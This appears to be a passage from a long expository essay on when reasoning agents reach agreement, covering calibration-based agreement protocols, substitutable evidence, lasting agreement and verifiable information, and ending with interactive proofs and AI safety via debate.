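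The hardness results limit how far Aaronson's more promising reply could extend to networks. Before anyone speaks, Carol can easily sample possible signals for the other agents, because the signals are independent once the hidden state is fixed. If she could also efficiently sample the combinations of signals consistent with what she has heard, she could almost always determine from a few samples whether an exact cover exists. So unless NP-complete problems are easier than almost everyone believes, no efficient method of sampling signals consistent with a conversation can work on every network.

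## Can calibration take the place of perfect Bayesian reasoning?

Aaronson's agents and Carol run into trouble because they have to compute posteriors or imitate someone who does. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) has a much weaker requirement, that each party's predictions be right on average in a sense that anyone can check against a record of past outcomes. It still gets Aaronson's bound on the number of messages.

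In their setting, Alice and Bob talk every day. Each morning they receive different evidence about some outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether it will rain (1 if so, 0 if not). Alice announces a prediction, Bob replies with his own, Alice revises hers, and so on until two successive predictions are less than ε apart. Both then see the outcome, and the next day begins. In the paper, Alice is a machine learning model and Bob is a human, perhaps a doctor who notices how a patient reacts to touch. There is no prior, the days need not have anything in common, and the results hold even if an adversary chooses the evidence and the outcomes.

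### Conversation calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes average v on the days when she predicts v. Conversation calibration also takes account of what the other party has just said. Alice satisfies it if, for every round k in which she replies to Bob and all values v and v′,

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0,

where yₜ is the outcome on day t and the sum runs over the days on which Bob said v′ in round k − 1 and Alice said v in round k. Bob's condition is the same with the roles reversed. The agreement theorem needs no condition on the opening prediction.

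Here are eight days that satisfy the definition, with ε = 0.1.

| Days | Alice, round 1 | Bob, round 2 | Alice, round 3 | Bob, round 4 | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Both days |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | One day |
| 5 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Already agreed | One day |

Bob says 0.75 on days 1 to 4, and it rains on three of them. He says 0.25 on days 5 to 8, and it rains on one. In round 3, Alice answers his 0.75 with 1 on two days, and it rains on both. She answers it with 0.5 on the other two days, and it rains on one. If she said 0.5 on all eight days in round 3 instead, she would still be calibrated, because it rains on half of them. But she would not be conversation calibrated, because it rains on three of the four days when Bob has just said 0.75.

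A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given all her evidence and the whole conversation. Conversation calibration requires this only given the last two announcements. If the parties round their predictions to one of ten values, there are 100 pairs to keep track of in each round, but 10¹⁰ possible conversations of ten messages.

The condition also rules out the kind of bias in Hanson's theorem. If Alice and Bob estimated the contents of many jars and learned each true count, Alice could not keep overcounting by 120 and still satisfy the condition.

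### Why calibrated parties soon agree

Take the m days on which Bob said v′ and Alice then said v. Outcomes on those days average v, so

Σ (v′ − yₜ)² = Σ (v − yₜ)² + m(v − v′)².

Alice's squared error is therefore lower than Bob's by (v − v′)² per day. If the conversation continues after she speaks, v and v′ differ by at least ε, so each such day contributes at least ε² to the reduction in squared error. On days that have already ended in agreement, the prediction and its error stay the same.

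As long as the conversation continues on more than a fraction δ of days, each round lowers the squared error, averaged over all days, by more than ε²δ. This error starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds.

In the table, the total squared error is 2 after round 1. It falls to 1.5 in round 2, when the prediction moves by 0.25 on all eight days, and to 1.25 in round 3, when it moves by 0.25 on four of them.

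This is close to Aaronson's argument, except that it tracks a squared error that falls instead of a squared estimate that rises. We can tighten it in a similar way. Bob's predictions in round 2 are already calibrated, so their average squared error is at most 1/4, and about 250 more rounds are enough.

Both parties have to meet the condition. Suppose outcomes average 0.5 and Bob says 0.2 whatever he hears. Alice can meet her condition by always answering 0.5, but they will never agree.

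In practice the parties can be only approximately calibrated, and they have to sort predictions into buckets because the same exact number may never come up twice. Collina and colleagues show that 2/(ε²δ) rounds are still enough after on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. For ε = δ = 0.1 that is a billion days, and the constants in the proof raise the figure above ten trillion. A "day" can be any case with a known outcome, so a busy system could process thousands in an afternoon, and the parties might become calibrated much sooner than the proof guarantees. Still, this approach replaces the large amount of computation that Aaronson's parties needed with a large amount of experience.

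### Several numbers, or only an action

The parties may want to predict d numbers at once, such as the probabilities of d possible diagnoses, and to agree on each to within ε. If Alice had to be calibrated given Bob's whole list, the number of cases to track would grow exponentially with d. Collina and colleagues therefore require conversation calibration for each number separately. The total squared error can start as high as d, and the bound on the number of rounds becomes d/(ε²δ). For ten numbers and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds.

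A doctor might prefer to name a treatment instead of giving numbers. Let U(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each party privately predicts y and announces the action that would be best if the prediction were right. U must be linear in y, as it is when y lists the probabilities of the possible results and the parties want to maximise expected utility. Conversation decision calibration requires, for every round in which Alice replies and every pair of actions a and a′,

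Σ (ŷₜ − yₜ) = 0,

where ŷₜ is Alice's private prediction and the sum runs over the days on which Bob proposed a′ and Alice replied with a. Again, Bob's condition mirrors hers.

Because utility is linear, Alice's estimate of how much better a is than a′ is right on average over those days. If she thinks Bob's action is worse than hers by more than ε, replacing it with hers raises utility by more than ε on average. Average utility can't exceed 1, so the parties agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 100 rounds, however many numbers y contains.

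The proof seems to miss one case. Under its definition, the parties agree only if each one's latest prediction puts the other's action within ε of the best. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, on some days, Bob predicts that a′ is better than a by 0.2. On half of those days Alice predicts that a′ is better by 0.41, and on the other half she predicts that a is better by 0.01. Both can be calibrated, since her estimates average to his. On the days when Alice prefers a, Bob's latest prediction still puts a 0.2 below a′, so the conversation continues, although Alice's switch from a′ to a gained only 0.01. We can repair the argument by ending the conversation as soon as the party whose turn it is finds the other's last proposal good enough.

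Parties who announce only actions can also agree too early. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example built like Aaronson's slow conversation. Alice sees b₁ and b₃ and Bob sees b₂, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One of two actions is correct, and the probability that it is the first is

1/2 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

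Suppose b₁ and b₃ are 1 and b₂ is −1. Alice starts at 0.7, and Bob is at 0.55 after inferring b₁ from her message. If they announce actions, both name the first one and neither changes, because Bob would have named it whatever b₂ was. If they announce probabilities, Alice can infer b₂ from Bob's 0.55 and moves to 0.45, which favours the second action. With these weights, parties who announce actions settle on the less likely one a quarter of the time.

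### Making any model conversation calibrated

Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into a party that is approximately conversation calibrated, whatever the other party does. The model supplies Alice's first prediction. For each later round, she keeps a separate forecaster for each bucket that Bob's last prediction can fall into. If Bob says 0.73 in round 2, she uses the round 3 forecaster for the bucket from 0.7 to 0.8. She announces that forecaster's prediction and updates the forecaster when she sees the outcome.

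Each forecaster uses a simple method from Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and three co-authors, for outcomes of 0 or 1. The forecaster has a grid of possible predictions and keeps a running total of how far each has been too high or too low. Each day, the forecaster finds two neighbouring predictions such that the lower one has, if anything, been too low and the upper one too high, and announces either of them. The day is then added to the upper prediction's total if the outcome is 1, and to the lower prediction's total if it is 0, which pushes that total back towards zero. After T days, changing the announced predictions by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. The average change needed per day shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

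The method takes very little computation, but after the first round Alice bases her predictions only on past outcomes and Bob's last number, without looking at her own evidence again. In the table, Alice told days 1 and 2 apart from days 3 and 4, although Bob had said 0.75 on all four. A party using this method would have no basis for distinguishing them. Over a long series of such days, it would learn to answer 0.75 with something close to 0.75, and the conversation would end there. It defers to Bob after correcting for his past errors, so two parties can satisfy the theorem while telling each other very little of what they know.

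In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a stronger condition, intended to make the parties combine their information, which the 2024 theorems don't guarantee. On the days when Bob says v′ and Alice replies v, her squared error must be no larger than that of any rule in a chosen class that predicts from her own evidence. If the class includes rules that always give the same number, the condition implies conversation calibration, because the best such number is the average outcome on those days.

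Shi and colleagues study reports that are overconfident or that drift towards what the previous speaker said. Their correction replaces each report with how often the outcome occurred in past cases with the same pair of reports. In their theoretical model, this recovers the undistorted prediction as long as different predictions still produce different reports. They also tested language models that each saw part of a maze and had to choose a move together. The models' written probabilities were often no more useful than the name of a move, but correcting them improved the choices consistently.

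### Perfect Bayesians as a special case

If Alice is a perfect Bayesian with a correct prior, she is conversation calibrated in the long run, whoever she talks to. Suppose each day's evidence and outcome are drawn together from that prior, independently of other days. Given everything Alice knows when she announces her posterior, that posterior is the outcome's true distribution. We can therefore treat the outcome as drawn only after she has spoken. Her prediction is then the true average of an outcome still to come, so over many days the errors within any group of predictions tend to cancel.

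In the nine-state example, Alice says 1/3 and Bob replies 1/2 in states 1 to 4. If the states come up equally often, the event {3, 4} occurs in half of those cases, which matches Bob's reply.

Collina and colleagues use this fact to prove a theorem about a single conversation. They imagine two Bayesians with a correct common prior who talk every day without end. Because the two already know the prior, they learn nothing useful from earlier days, and the length of the conversation has the same distribution each day. At most a share δ of the conversations are long, so the first is long with probability at most δ, even if the later ones never take place. This gives bounds of 3d/(ε²δ) messages for d numbers and 3/(2εδ) + 1 for actions. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 3,000 messages for one number and 151 for actions. With one number, the bound matches Aaronson's theorem except for a factor of 3, which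 comes from splitting the allowed failure probability three ways and could be removed.

Bayesians with a common prior are guaranteed to be conversation calibrated only if that prior is correct, which Aumann never assumed. His theorem still applies to Bayesians who share a badly wrong prior, but they may not be conversation calibrated. Calibration therefore requires less of the parties' reasoning than Aumann's theorem does, but it also requires their predictions to fit actual outcomes.

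### More parties, and agreement that lasts

With n parties, Collina and colleagues make one party the hub. The hub must be conversation calibrated with respect to each other party separately, while the other parties need to be conversation calibrated only with respect to the hub. The conversation ends when every party is within ε/2 of the hub, and therefore within ε of every other party.

One theorem gives a bound of 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, and another gives one that approaches 4n/(ε²δ) as the number of days grows. But the proof seems to support only a weaker result. If the conversation still continues on more than a share δ of days after every party has spoken once, some party must have differed from the hub by at least ε/2 on about δ/n of all days. The hub's average squared error then falls by about ε²δ/(4n). There can therefore be at most 4n/(ε²δ) such cycles, each of which takes n messages.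 With ten parties and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 400,000 messages instead of 20,000 or 40,000.

These conversations stop at the first agreement, even though another message might have ended it. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, define lasting agreement as the point after which the agreed action would never change if the parties kept talking. They study parties who know the joint distribution of their observations, and construct problems in which a few well-chosen bits would lead to the best decision, but reaching lasting agreement can take a number of steps proportional to the number of observations a party might have made. Alice could instead send her observation directly, which takes only 20 bits if there are a million possible observations.

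### A single question, or a claim that nobody settles

Learning from outcomes can bring predictors closer to agreement even without communicating. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) bounds the average squared difference between the predictions of two models trained on independent samples without coordination. For several common training methods, this average difference shrinks to zero as training continues or the models grow. But like the conversation theorems, this result is about averages over many cases.

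Conversation calibration doesn't help with a single question. If Alice makes only one prediction about one day's rain, the only calibrated answer is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration can help only when the question belongs to a long series, and even then the question may be in the fraction δ on which the parties fail to agree.

The choice of series also matters. Suppose half the questions are about events that always happen and half about events that never do. Alice and Bob can both say 0.5 every time, satisfy the condition perfectly and agree at once.

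Mathematical claims cause no special difficulty if somebody settles them. Suppose each day's question is whether a new 87-digit odd number is prime, and a conclusive test gives the answer that evening. In the earlier primality example, Alice's test returned a pass, so she announced 3.9%, and if Bob had also seen a pass, he would have replied 13.9%. We needed impossible worlds and a prior over them to make sense of those probabilities for one number. With many numbers, we can count how often the number is prime when this exchange occurs, and the frequency should be close to 13.9%. The regress of unfinished calculations also disappears, because the condition applies to what Alice announces, however she arrived at it.

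The record can also expose a mistaken prior. The other Bob, who thought that some composites often pass and the rest never do, ended at 7.5%. If every composite actually passes a quarter of the time, the numbers to which he assigns 7.5% will be prime almost twice as often as he predicts, and he can correct for that.

If nobody ever proves or refutes a conjecture, Alice can't use it to update her forecasters, and nobody can calculate the squared error. The parties could still apply the corrections they learned from settled claims. If the conjecture were like a random draw from the same source as those claims, the argument about a single Bayesian conversation would apply here too, and the parties would probably agree quickly.

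But mathematicians tend to settle the easier claims first. Suppose Alice gives many claims a probability of 0.8, and 80% of the settled ones turn out to be true. She will then look perfectly calibrated to Bob, even if only half of the unsettled ones are true.

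## Is the belief that agents agree on more accurate?

Calibrated parties can agree at once by both saying 1/2 every day, and perfect Bayesians can also agree on 1/2 without learning the answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different bit, and each must give the probability that the two bits differ. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's bit is equally likely to match hers or differ, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Each would have said this in every state, so the announcements rule nothing out, the posteriors are common knowledge and the standard protocol stops. If either had announced their bit instead, the other would have known the answer.

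In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis contrasted agents who exchange posteriors with agents who exchange all their information. Both procedures end in agreement, but not always on the same probability. Exchanging only posteriors can also convey part of the agents' information and lose the rest. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice. Alice and Bob each see one of the two tosses at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each initially assigns 90% to the coin favouring heads, and after exchanging posteriors both settle on about 94%. Had they also told each other which toss they saw, they would have reached 99% if the tosses were different and stayed at 90% if they were the same.

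Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such failures are, in a certain sense, rare. If y is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, Alice says 0.51 when x is 0 and 0.49 when x is 1. Bob can infer x from her number, so he then announces 0 or 1. This result is less reassuring for bounded agents, because Alice would need about 10,000 samples to tell 0.49 from 0.51 fairly reliably, and if she rounds to the nearest tenth, she says 0.5 whatever x is.

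### Evidence that overlaps

In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call the two-bit outcome a false consensus and give a condition that rules it out. They measure evidence by mutual information. I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W, and I(X; W | H) is the average reduction for someone who already knows H. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty.

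Let W be the answer, Xᵢ the private information of agent i, and H everything the agents have announced. The agents are in ε-MI consensus if, for every i,

I(Xᵢ; W | H) ≤ ε.

When agents reach ε-MI consensus, an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation would gain at most ε bits about W from seeing any one agent's information. Kong and Schoenebeck call the agents' information substitutes if each agent's information is independent of the others' once W is fixed. They prove that if n agents have a common prior and their information is substitutes, then at ε-MI consensus they have failed to pool at most nε bits about W. For ten agents and ε = 0.01, that is at most 0.1 bits.

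With two agents, whose information is X and Y, the proof starts from

I(X, Y; W) = I(X; W) + I(Y; W | X)

and

I(Y; W | X) = I(Y; W) + I(X; Y | W) − I(X; Y).

For substitutes, I(X; Y | W) is zero, so knowing X can only make Y less valuable. In the two-bit example, I(X; Y) is zero but I(X; Y | W) is one bit, because each bit determines the other once we know whether they differ. Bob's bit is worth nothing by itself but a full bit to somebody who knows Alice's. The argument still holds when the agents converse, because each message depends only on the speaker's own information and on earlier messages.

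The results of the two primality tests are substitutes because they are independent given whether the number is prime. When Alice and Bob exchanged exact posteriors, they reached 13.9%, just as they would have by sharing their test results. Exchanging exact posteriors always pools the information in substitutes completely in one round, so the theorem matters most when agents send rounded or noisy messages.

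Agents with complementary evidence may also have a reason to hold it back. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a prediction market that uses a logarithmic score to pay each trader for improving the forecast. A trader's expected payment equals the mutual information she adds. If Alice can trade before and after Bob, she should reveal her evidence immediately if it substitutes for Bob's and wait if it complements his. In the two-bit example, she earns nothing by revealing x first, but the full bit by revealing it after Bob has revealed y.

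### From close agreement to accuracy

Independence given the answer is a strong assumption, because two doctors who look at the same blurred scan may make the same mistake. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses a condition based on diminishing returns. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's estimates, and let c be the estimate they would share if they pooled all their information. They ε-agree if the average of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε. Alice is ε-accurate if the average of (a − c)² is at most ε, and likewise for Bob.

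Any conversation narrows Alice's possible evidence to some set S and Bob's to some set T, so the pairs that remain possible form a rectangle, S × T. The rectangle substitutes condition requires that, within every rectangle, learning Alice's evidence would lower Bob's expected squared error by no more than it would lower the error of an onlooker who knows only the rectangle. The two-bit example violates this condition, because learning Alice's evidence lowers Bob's expected squared error by 1/4 and doesn't lower the onlooker's.

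Under the substitutes condition, any conversation that ends in ε-agreement leaves both agents 10ε^(1/3)-accurate. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands. If the agents nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same band, so telling Bob which band Alice's estimate is in would barely change his own. If an onlooker knew only Alice's band, learning the rest of her evidence could only move the onlooker's estimate within that band. Under the condition, that evidence can't be worth more to Bob than to the onlooker, so Bob's estimate must already be close to the pooled estimate.

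The guarantee requires extremely close agreement. To ensure a typical error of 0.1, ε must be 10⁻⁹, a typical gap of about 0.00006 between the agents. If the gap is larger than about 0.008, the bound is no better than the 1/4 that holds for any Bayesian. The theorem also implies that, under the condition, agents who ε-agree remain in 10ε^(1/3)-agreement however long they keep talking. If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the error bound rises by only δ.

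The condition must hold in every rectangle, including small ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a coin toss, and each also sees a private bit. They want to estimate a quantity that is 1/2 for heads plus 1/2 if the bits differ. Alice's evidence is worth 1/16 to an onlooker, who learns the toss, and 1/16 to Bob, who learns whether the bits differ, so there are no increasing returns overall. But once everybody knows the toss, only the two-bit problem remains, and Alice and Bob agree on the wrong number from the start.

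Whether evidence has diminishing returns also depends on how we measure error. In the primality example, one test lowers the expected squared error by about 0.0003, and a second test lowers it by a further 0.0010. The tests therefore violate rectangle substitutes, although they satisfy Kong and Schoenebeck's definition. Measured in bits, the first test lowers the expected error by 0.0198 and the second by 0.0192, so returns do diminish. Frongillo and colleagues extend their results to a broad family of error measures, including the one measured in bits. They point out that under squared error, probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻² for a catastrophe count as close agreement.

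In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of two medical tests whose evidence might not be substitutable because they detect different subtypes of a disease and so complement each other.

### A benchmark that needs no prior

These results assume perfect Bayesians with a known common prior. *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, returns to the setting where Alice and Bob talk every day and see each outcome. It compares their final predictions with those of a class of joint rules, which use both Alice's and Bob's evidence. Alice and Bob also each have a class of rules that use only their own evidence.

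The weak learning condition connects the three classes. For any distribution of evidence and outcomes, if some joint rule beats the best constant prediction by γ in expected squared error, then some rule in Alice's class or Bob's class must beat that constant prediction by at least w(γ). The value w(γ) can be much smaller than γ, but it must increase with γ.

Suppose this holds and each party also meets the stronger condition from the same paper, that no rule in its own class would have done better on the days with a given pair of successive predictions. Then the average daily shortfall of the final predictions against the best joint rule in hindsight shrinks to zero as the number of days grows. This is because the parties' successive predictions nearly coincide at some round, so a single set of predictions nearly meets both parties' conditions. If a joint rule beat these predictions on the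 days when they equal v, a rule in one party's own class would also beat them on those days, which that party's condition rules out. If the parties meet their conditions only up to an average error of r, the joint shortfall is at most 2w⁻¹(r), plus a term for the remaining difference between their predictions.

Linear rules of bounded size satisfy weak learning with w(γ) proportional to γ². A joint linear rule is the sum of a part that uses Alice's evidence and a part that uses Bob's. If the sum tracks the outcome, at least one part must track it too.

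Weak learning is a weaker condition than substitutes. Suppose Alice reads a thermometer and Bob knows how far off it is. The temperature is the reading minus the error, which is a linear rule. Bob's evidence is useless alone but valuable to anyone who knows the reading, so his evidence and Alice's are not substitutes. But Alice's first estimate reveals the reading, and Bob can then subtract the error. The conversation is essential because Bob's opening estimate would be the same every day, so no formula could extract the error from it. Collina and colleagues prove that conversation can be essential in this way even when the best rule for each party and the best joint rule are all linear.

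With the two bits, no linear rule in x and y does better than always predicting 1/2, so parties who always say 1/2 meet the guarantee. Adding the rule "predict 1 if x and y differ" to the joint class would make the weak learning condition fail, because neither party alone can beat 1/2. Collina and colleagues show that their method needs this condition, because whenever it fails, some predictions satisfy both parties' individual conditions but do worse than a joint rule.

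They also apply their theorem to a single conversation between Bayesians with a correct common prior. Whatever that prior is, the estimate the Bayesians agree on is on average about as accurate as the best bounded linear rule applied to the combined evidence.

### Lasting agreement on a poor action

Bedaywi and colleagues measure how much worse agreement can be than the best use of all the evidence. Their agents each announce the action they think best, and a third party who hears only these messages then acts. Agreement is lasting, meaning that further talk can't change it, when the same action has the highest expected reward for each agent, given any observation of that agent's that the messages haven't ruled out. In ε-lasting agreement, the action's expected reward may be up to ε below the highest.

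Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer earns almost 1, or exactly 1 if the digits are 00. Each sees only one number, so every answer is equally likely to be right, and both name 00 for the tiny bonus. They reach lasting agreement immediately but are right only 1% of the time, even though their two numbers together determine the answer. The two-bit example is the same game with each number either 0 or 1 and only the last binary digit of the sum to name.

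In general, if b bits of messages would be enough for two agents to earn an expected reward of α, then agents in lasting agreement earn at least α · 2^(−b/2), provided that no reward is negative. The digits example shows that they can earn about this little. The guarantee becomes weaker as more agents share the information.

A simple game shows why lasting agreement can take so long to reach. Suppose Alice and Bob receive whole numbers from 1 to a million that are either equal or one apart, and must say which. Each equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each unequal pair. An agent whose number is neither 1 nor a million gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and says "different". An agent with 1 or a million has only one neighbouring number to consider, so they give "equal" a probability of 60% and say "equal". If both say "different", they learn only that neither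 has an end number. They then face the same problem with a slightly shorter range, and need about 250,000 rounds on average. They could settle the question at once if each sent one bit saying whether their number was odd or even.

### Choosing what to send

Bedaywi and colleagues' own protocol searches for such bits. From a full table of observations, probabilities and rewards, an algorithm chooses sets of Alice's possible observations and sets of Bob's. Each agent says which of their sets contain what they saw, and the third party takes the best action given the answers. The algorithm chooses the sets so that these answers preserve the average reward of every action on every rectangle, up to a small error weighted by the rectangle's probability. No short protocol can then do much better than revealing these answers.

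If b bits would be enough to earn α, with no limit on computation, the protocol earns at least α − δ with on the order of

2ᵇ · min(m, 2ᵇ)/δ²

bits, where m is the number of actions. The running time is polynomial in m, 1/δ and the number of possible observations. The method needs neither substitutes nor weak learning, only the existence of a short protocol, which weak learning already implies. It therefore covers the two-bit example, where two bits are enough.

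The number of bits in the guarantee doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it is large. For the game with neighbouring numbers, b and m are both 2, and with δ = 0.1 the formula gives 800 bits before any constant factor. Alice and Bob could send each other their numbers in full with 40 bits. Full disclosure would take 800 bits only if each had about 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations, and no computer could process a table of that size. In practice the algorithm might use far fewer bits than the guarantee allows, because it tries coarse divisions first. In this game, one set for each agent, the even numbers, would be enough.

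Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, an efficient algorithm whose decisions must be perfect will sometimes have to use roughly 2^(b−2) bits when b would do. For b = 10, that is 256 bits. In the proof, Alice and Bob each receive a point in a network and must say whether they have the same point or two connected ones. If they can colour the network so that connected points always have different colours, Alice can send her colour and Bob can say whether his matches. Conversely, any protocol that always succeeds with k bits gives a colouring with at most 2ᵏ colours. Finding a colouring with few colours is NP-hard, even if the algorithm may use far more colours than necessary. The game with neighbouring numbers is an easy case because its network is a line, so odd and even can serve as two colours.

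### Calculations that help only together

Two bounded agents can easily recreate the two-bit example by dividing up a calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether the number of primes below some large bound is even. Alice counts the primes in the lower half of the range and Bob counts those in the upper half. Neither count is a reason to favour "even" or "odd" for the total, so both say 1/2. They agree immediately, but their shared belief is no more accurate than if neither had counted.

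People can convey slightly informative partial results by exchanging exact estimates. Suppose a conjecture is true exactly when ten independent lemmas all hold, each with probability 1/2. Alice has proved five of them and Bob the other five, so each gives the conjecture a probability of 1/32. If either had refuted a lemma, they would have said 0, so Bob can infer from Alice's estimate that her five lemmas hold, and he can announce 1.

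But agents who stop when their estimates are within 0.1 of each other would stop before anyone speaks, because their estimates are always 0 or 1/32. They would do so even when they have a complete proof between them. An average measure of accuracy barely reflects this failure. All ten lemmas hold in only one state in 1,024, so an agent who always says 0 has an average squared error below 0.001.

In both examples, Bob could answer the question if Alice sent him one bit, telling him either whether her count is even or whether her five lemmas hold. They know which bit to send because they know how they divided the work. Agents who have worked separately would have to find the right bit. To search for it, the coarsening algorithm would need a table with an entry for every pair of results their calculations might have produced, and each additional yes-or-no calculation doubles the size of that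 table.

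## What does showing the argument add to stating the conclusion?

Agents who don't know which bit to send can show each other their reasoning instead. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that 8,051 isn't prime. She could give him an estimate, such as a 95% chance that it is composite, or her evidence, perhaps that a friend looked the number up in a table. She could also show him her calculation, in which she tried one possible factor after another, or give him a proof: 8,051 = 83 × 97.

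To learn from the estimate, Bob has to work out what Alice would have announced in other states. With the evidence, he doesn't have to do that, and he can settle some questions that estimates leave open, as in the two-bit example. But he still has to calculate what the evidence implies, which depends on his prior. The steps let him look for mistakes, so he could have caught the inference that Alice missed in the nine-state example. But checking all of them may take as long as doing the calculation himself. He can check the proof with one multiplication, while Alice needed 23 divisions to reach 83 if she found the proof by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn. The difference grows with larger numbers. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way for it to recover them from their product.

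A proof can therefore end a disagreement. After one multiplication, Bob is certain that 8,051 is composite, whatever he thought before. He needn't share Alice's prior, know her partition, or trust her honesty or her arithmetic. If she shows him the factors openly and it is common knowledge that both can multiply, that fact becomes common knowledge too. Primes also have short certificates, though less obvious ones, so Bob could give Alice a quick way to check his result for the 200-digit number.

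Exact cover is in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. If Carol's network contains an exact cover, anyone who has found it can show it to her, and she can confirm that it includes every item exactly once. If the network contains none, nobody knows of a type of short proof that would always convince her.

### Knowledge that an agent keeps to herself

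Alice's knowledge can limit disagreement even before she shows it to anyone. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) studies agents with different priors who can trade a security, an asset whose payment depends on the state. There is common knowledge trade if the agents' expected values for the security differ and those values are common knowledge.

Let M again be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. The security is threshold verifiable if it pays the same amount throughout M, or if some agent has two cells in M such that every payment in one is below every payment in the other. An oil expert might have two such cells for the value of a well if her tests can come out clearly good or clearly bad. "Verifiable" here means that in either cell she would know which side of a threshold the value is on, even if she could not convince anybody else.

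Galanis proves that a security is threshold verifiable exactly when no set of priors allows common knowledge trade, provided that the priors give every state positive probability. Suppose one agent, the expert, has two cells such that the security always pays less in one than in the other. Her expected value is then lower in the first cell whatever her prior, so that value can't be common knowledge. If no agent has two such cells, the ranges of payments in each agent's cells all overlap. We can then choose a prior for each agent that gives her the same expected value in all her cells, and make these values differ between agents. This half of the proof assumes that the security pays a different amount in every state.

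Trade can arise in the two-bit example if Alice and Bob have different priors. Suppose a security pays 1 if the bits match and −1 if they differ. Alice's prior gives a probability of 2/3 to the bits differing, and Bob's gives 2/3 to their matching. Whatever they see, the security's expected value is −1/3 for her and 1/3 for him, so they are willing to trade even though their two bits together determine the payment.

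Galanis then adds a fifth state in which the security pays 5 and Alice knows it. Her expected value is no longer the same in every state, so common knowledge trade is impossible at first. But if she announces anything other than 5, Bob rules out the new state, and they go back to disagreeing about the two bits forever. Galanis shows that they agree if threshold verifiability still holds once the announcements have stopped changing anyone's information. But by then every agent's expected value is constant across M, so the condition can hold only if the payment is constant too, which means everyone must already know it.

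### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Bob may be unable to check a whole argument, but he can sometimes test a claim by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a stronger prover it doesn't trust. Suppose Bob is colour-blind and Alice claims that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she is always right. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

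Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover with unlimited computing power. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical methods need a precise mathematical description of the computation, so they don't carry over to arguments in which some steps are human judgements, such as whether a passage in a contract is correct.

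Debate adds a second strong reasoner, who looks for the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. In one of its examples, Alice says how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. Suppose she claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. If her counts for the two halves add up to seven, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and they continue until only one number is left for the judge to test.

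| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | Her claims for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |

The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Alice loses. If she had given the correct total, she could have defended whichever half Bob picked. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes only 100 rounds, and the judge still only has to do addition and test a single number.

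Longer debates can settle harder questions. Let H be the quick procedure by which the judge decides. When only Alice speaks, she wins on a question q if there is a statement x for which H(q, x) is "yes". The questions that can be settled this way form the class NP. If Bob can reply, she needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every reply y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many statements and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result holds when some steps depend on human judgement.

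Perfect play is hard for bounded agents. To know which half is wrong, Bob must be able to count the primes in it himself. Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power, and they say that debate's usefulness in practice depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Writing out every step

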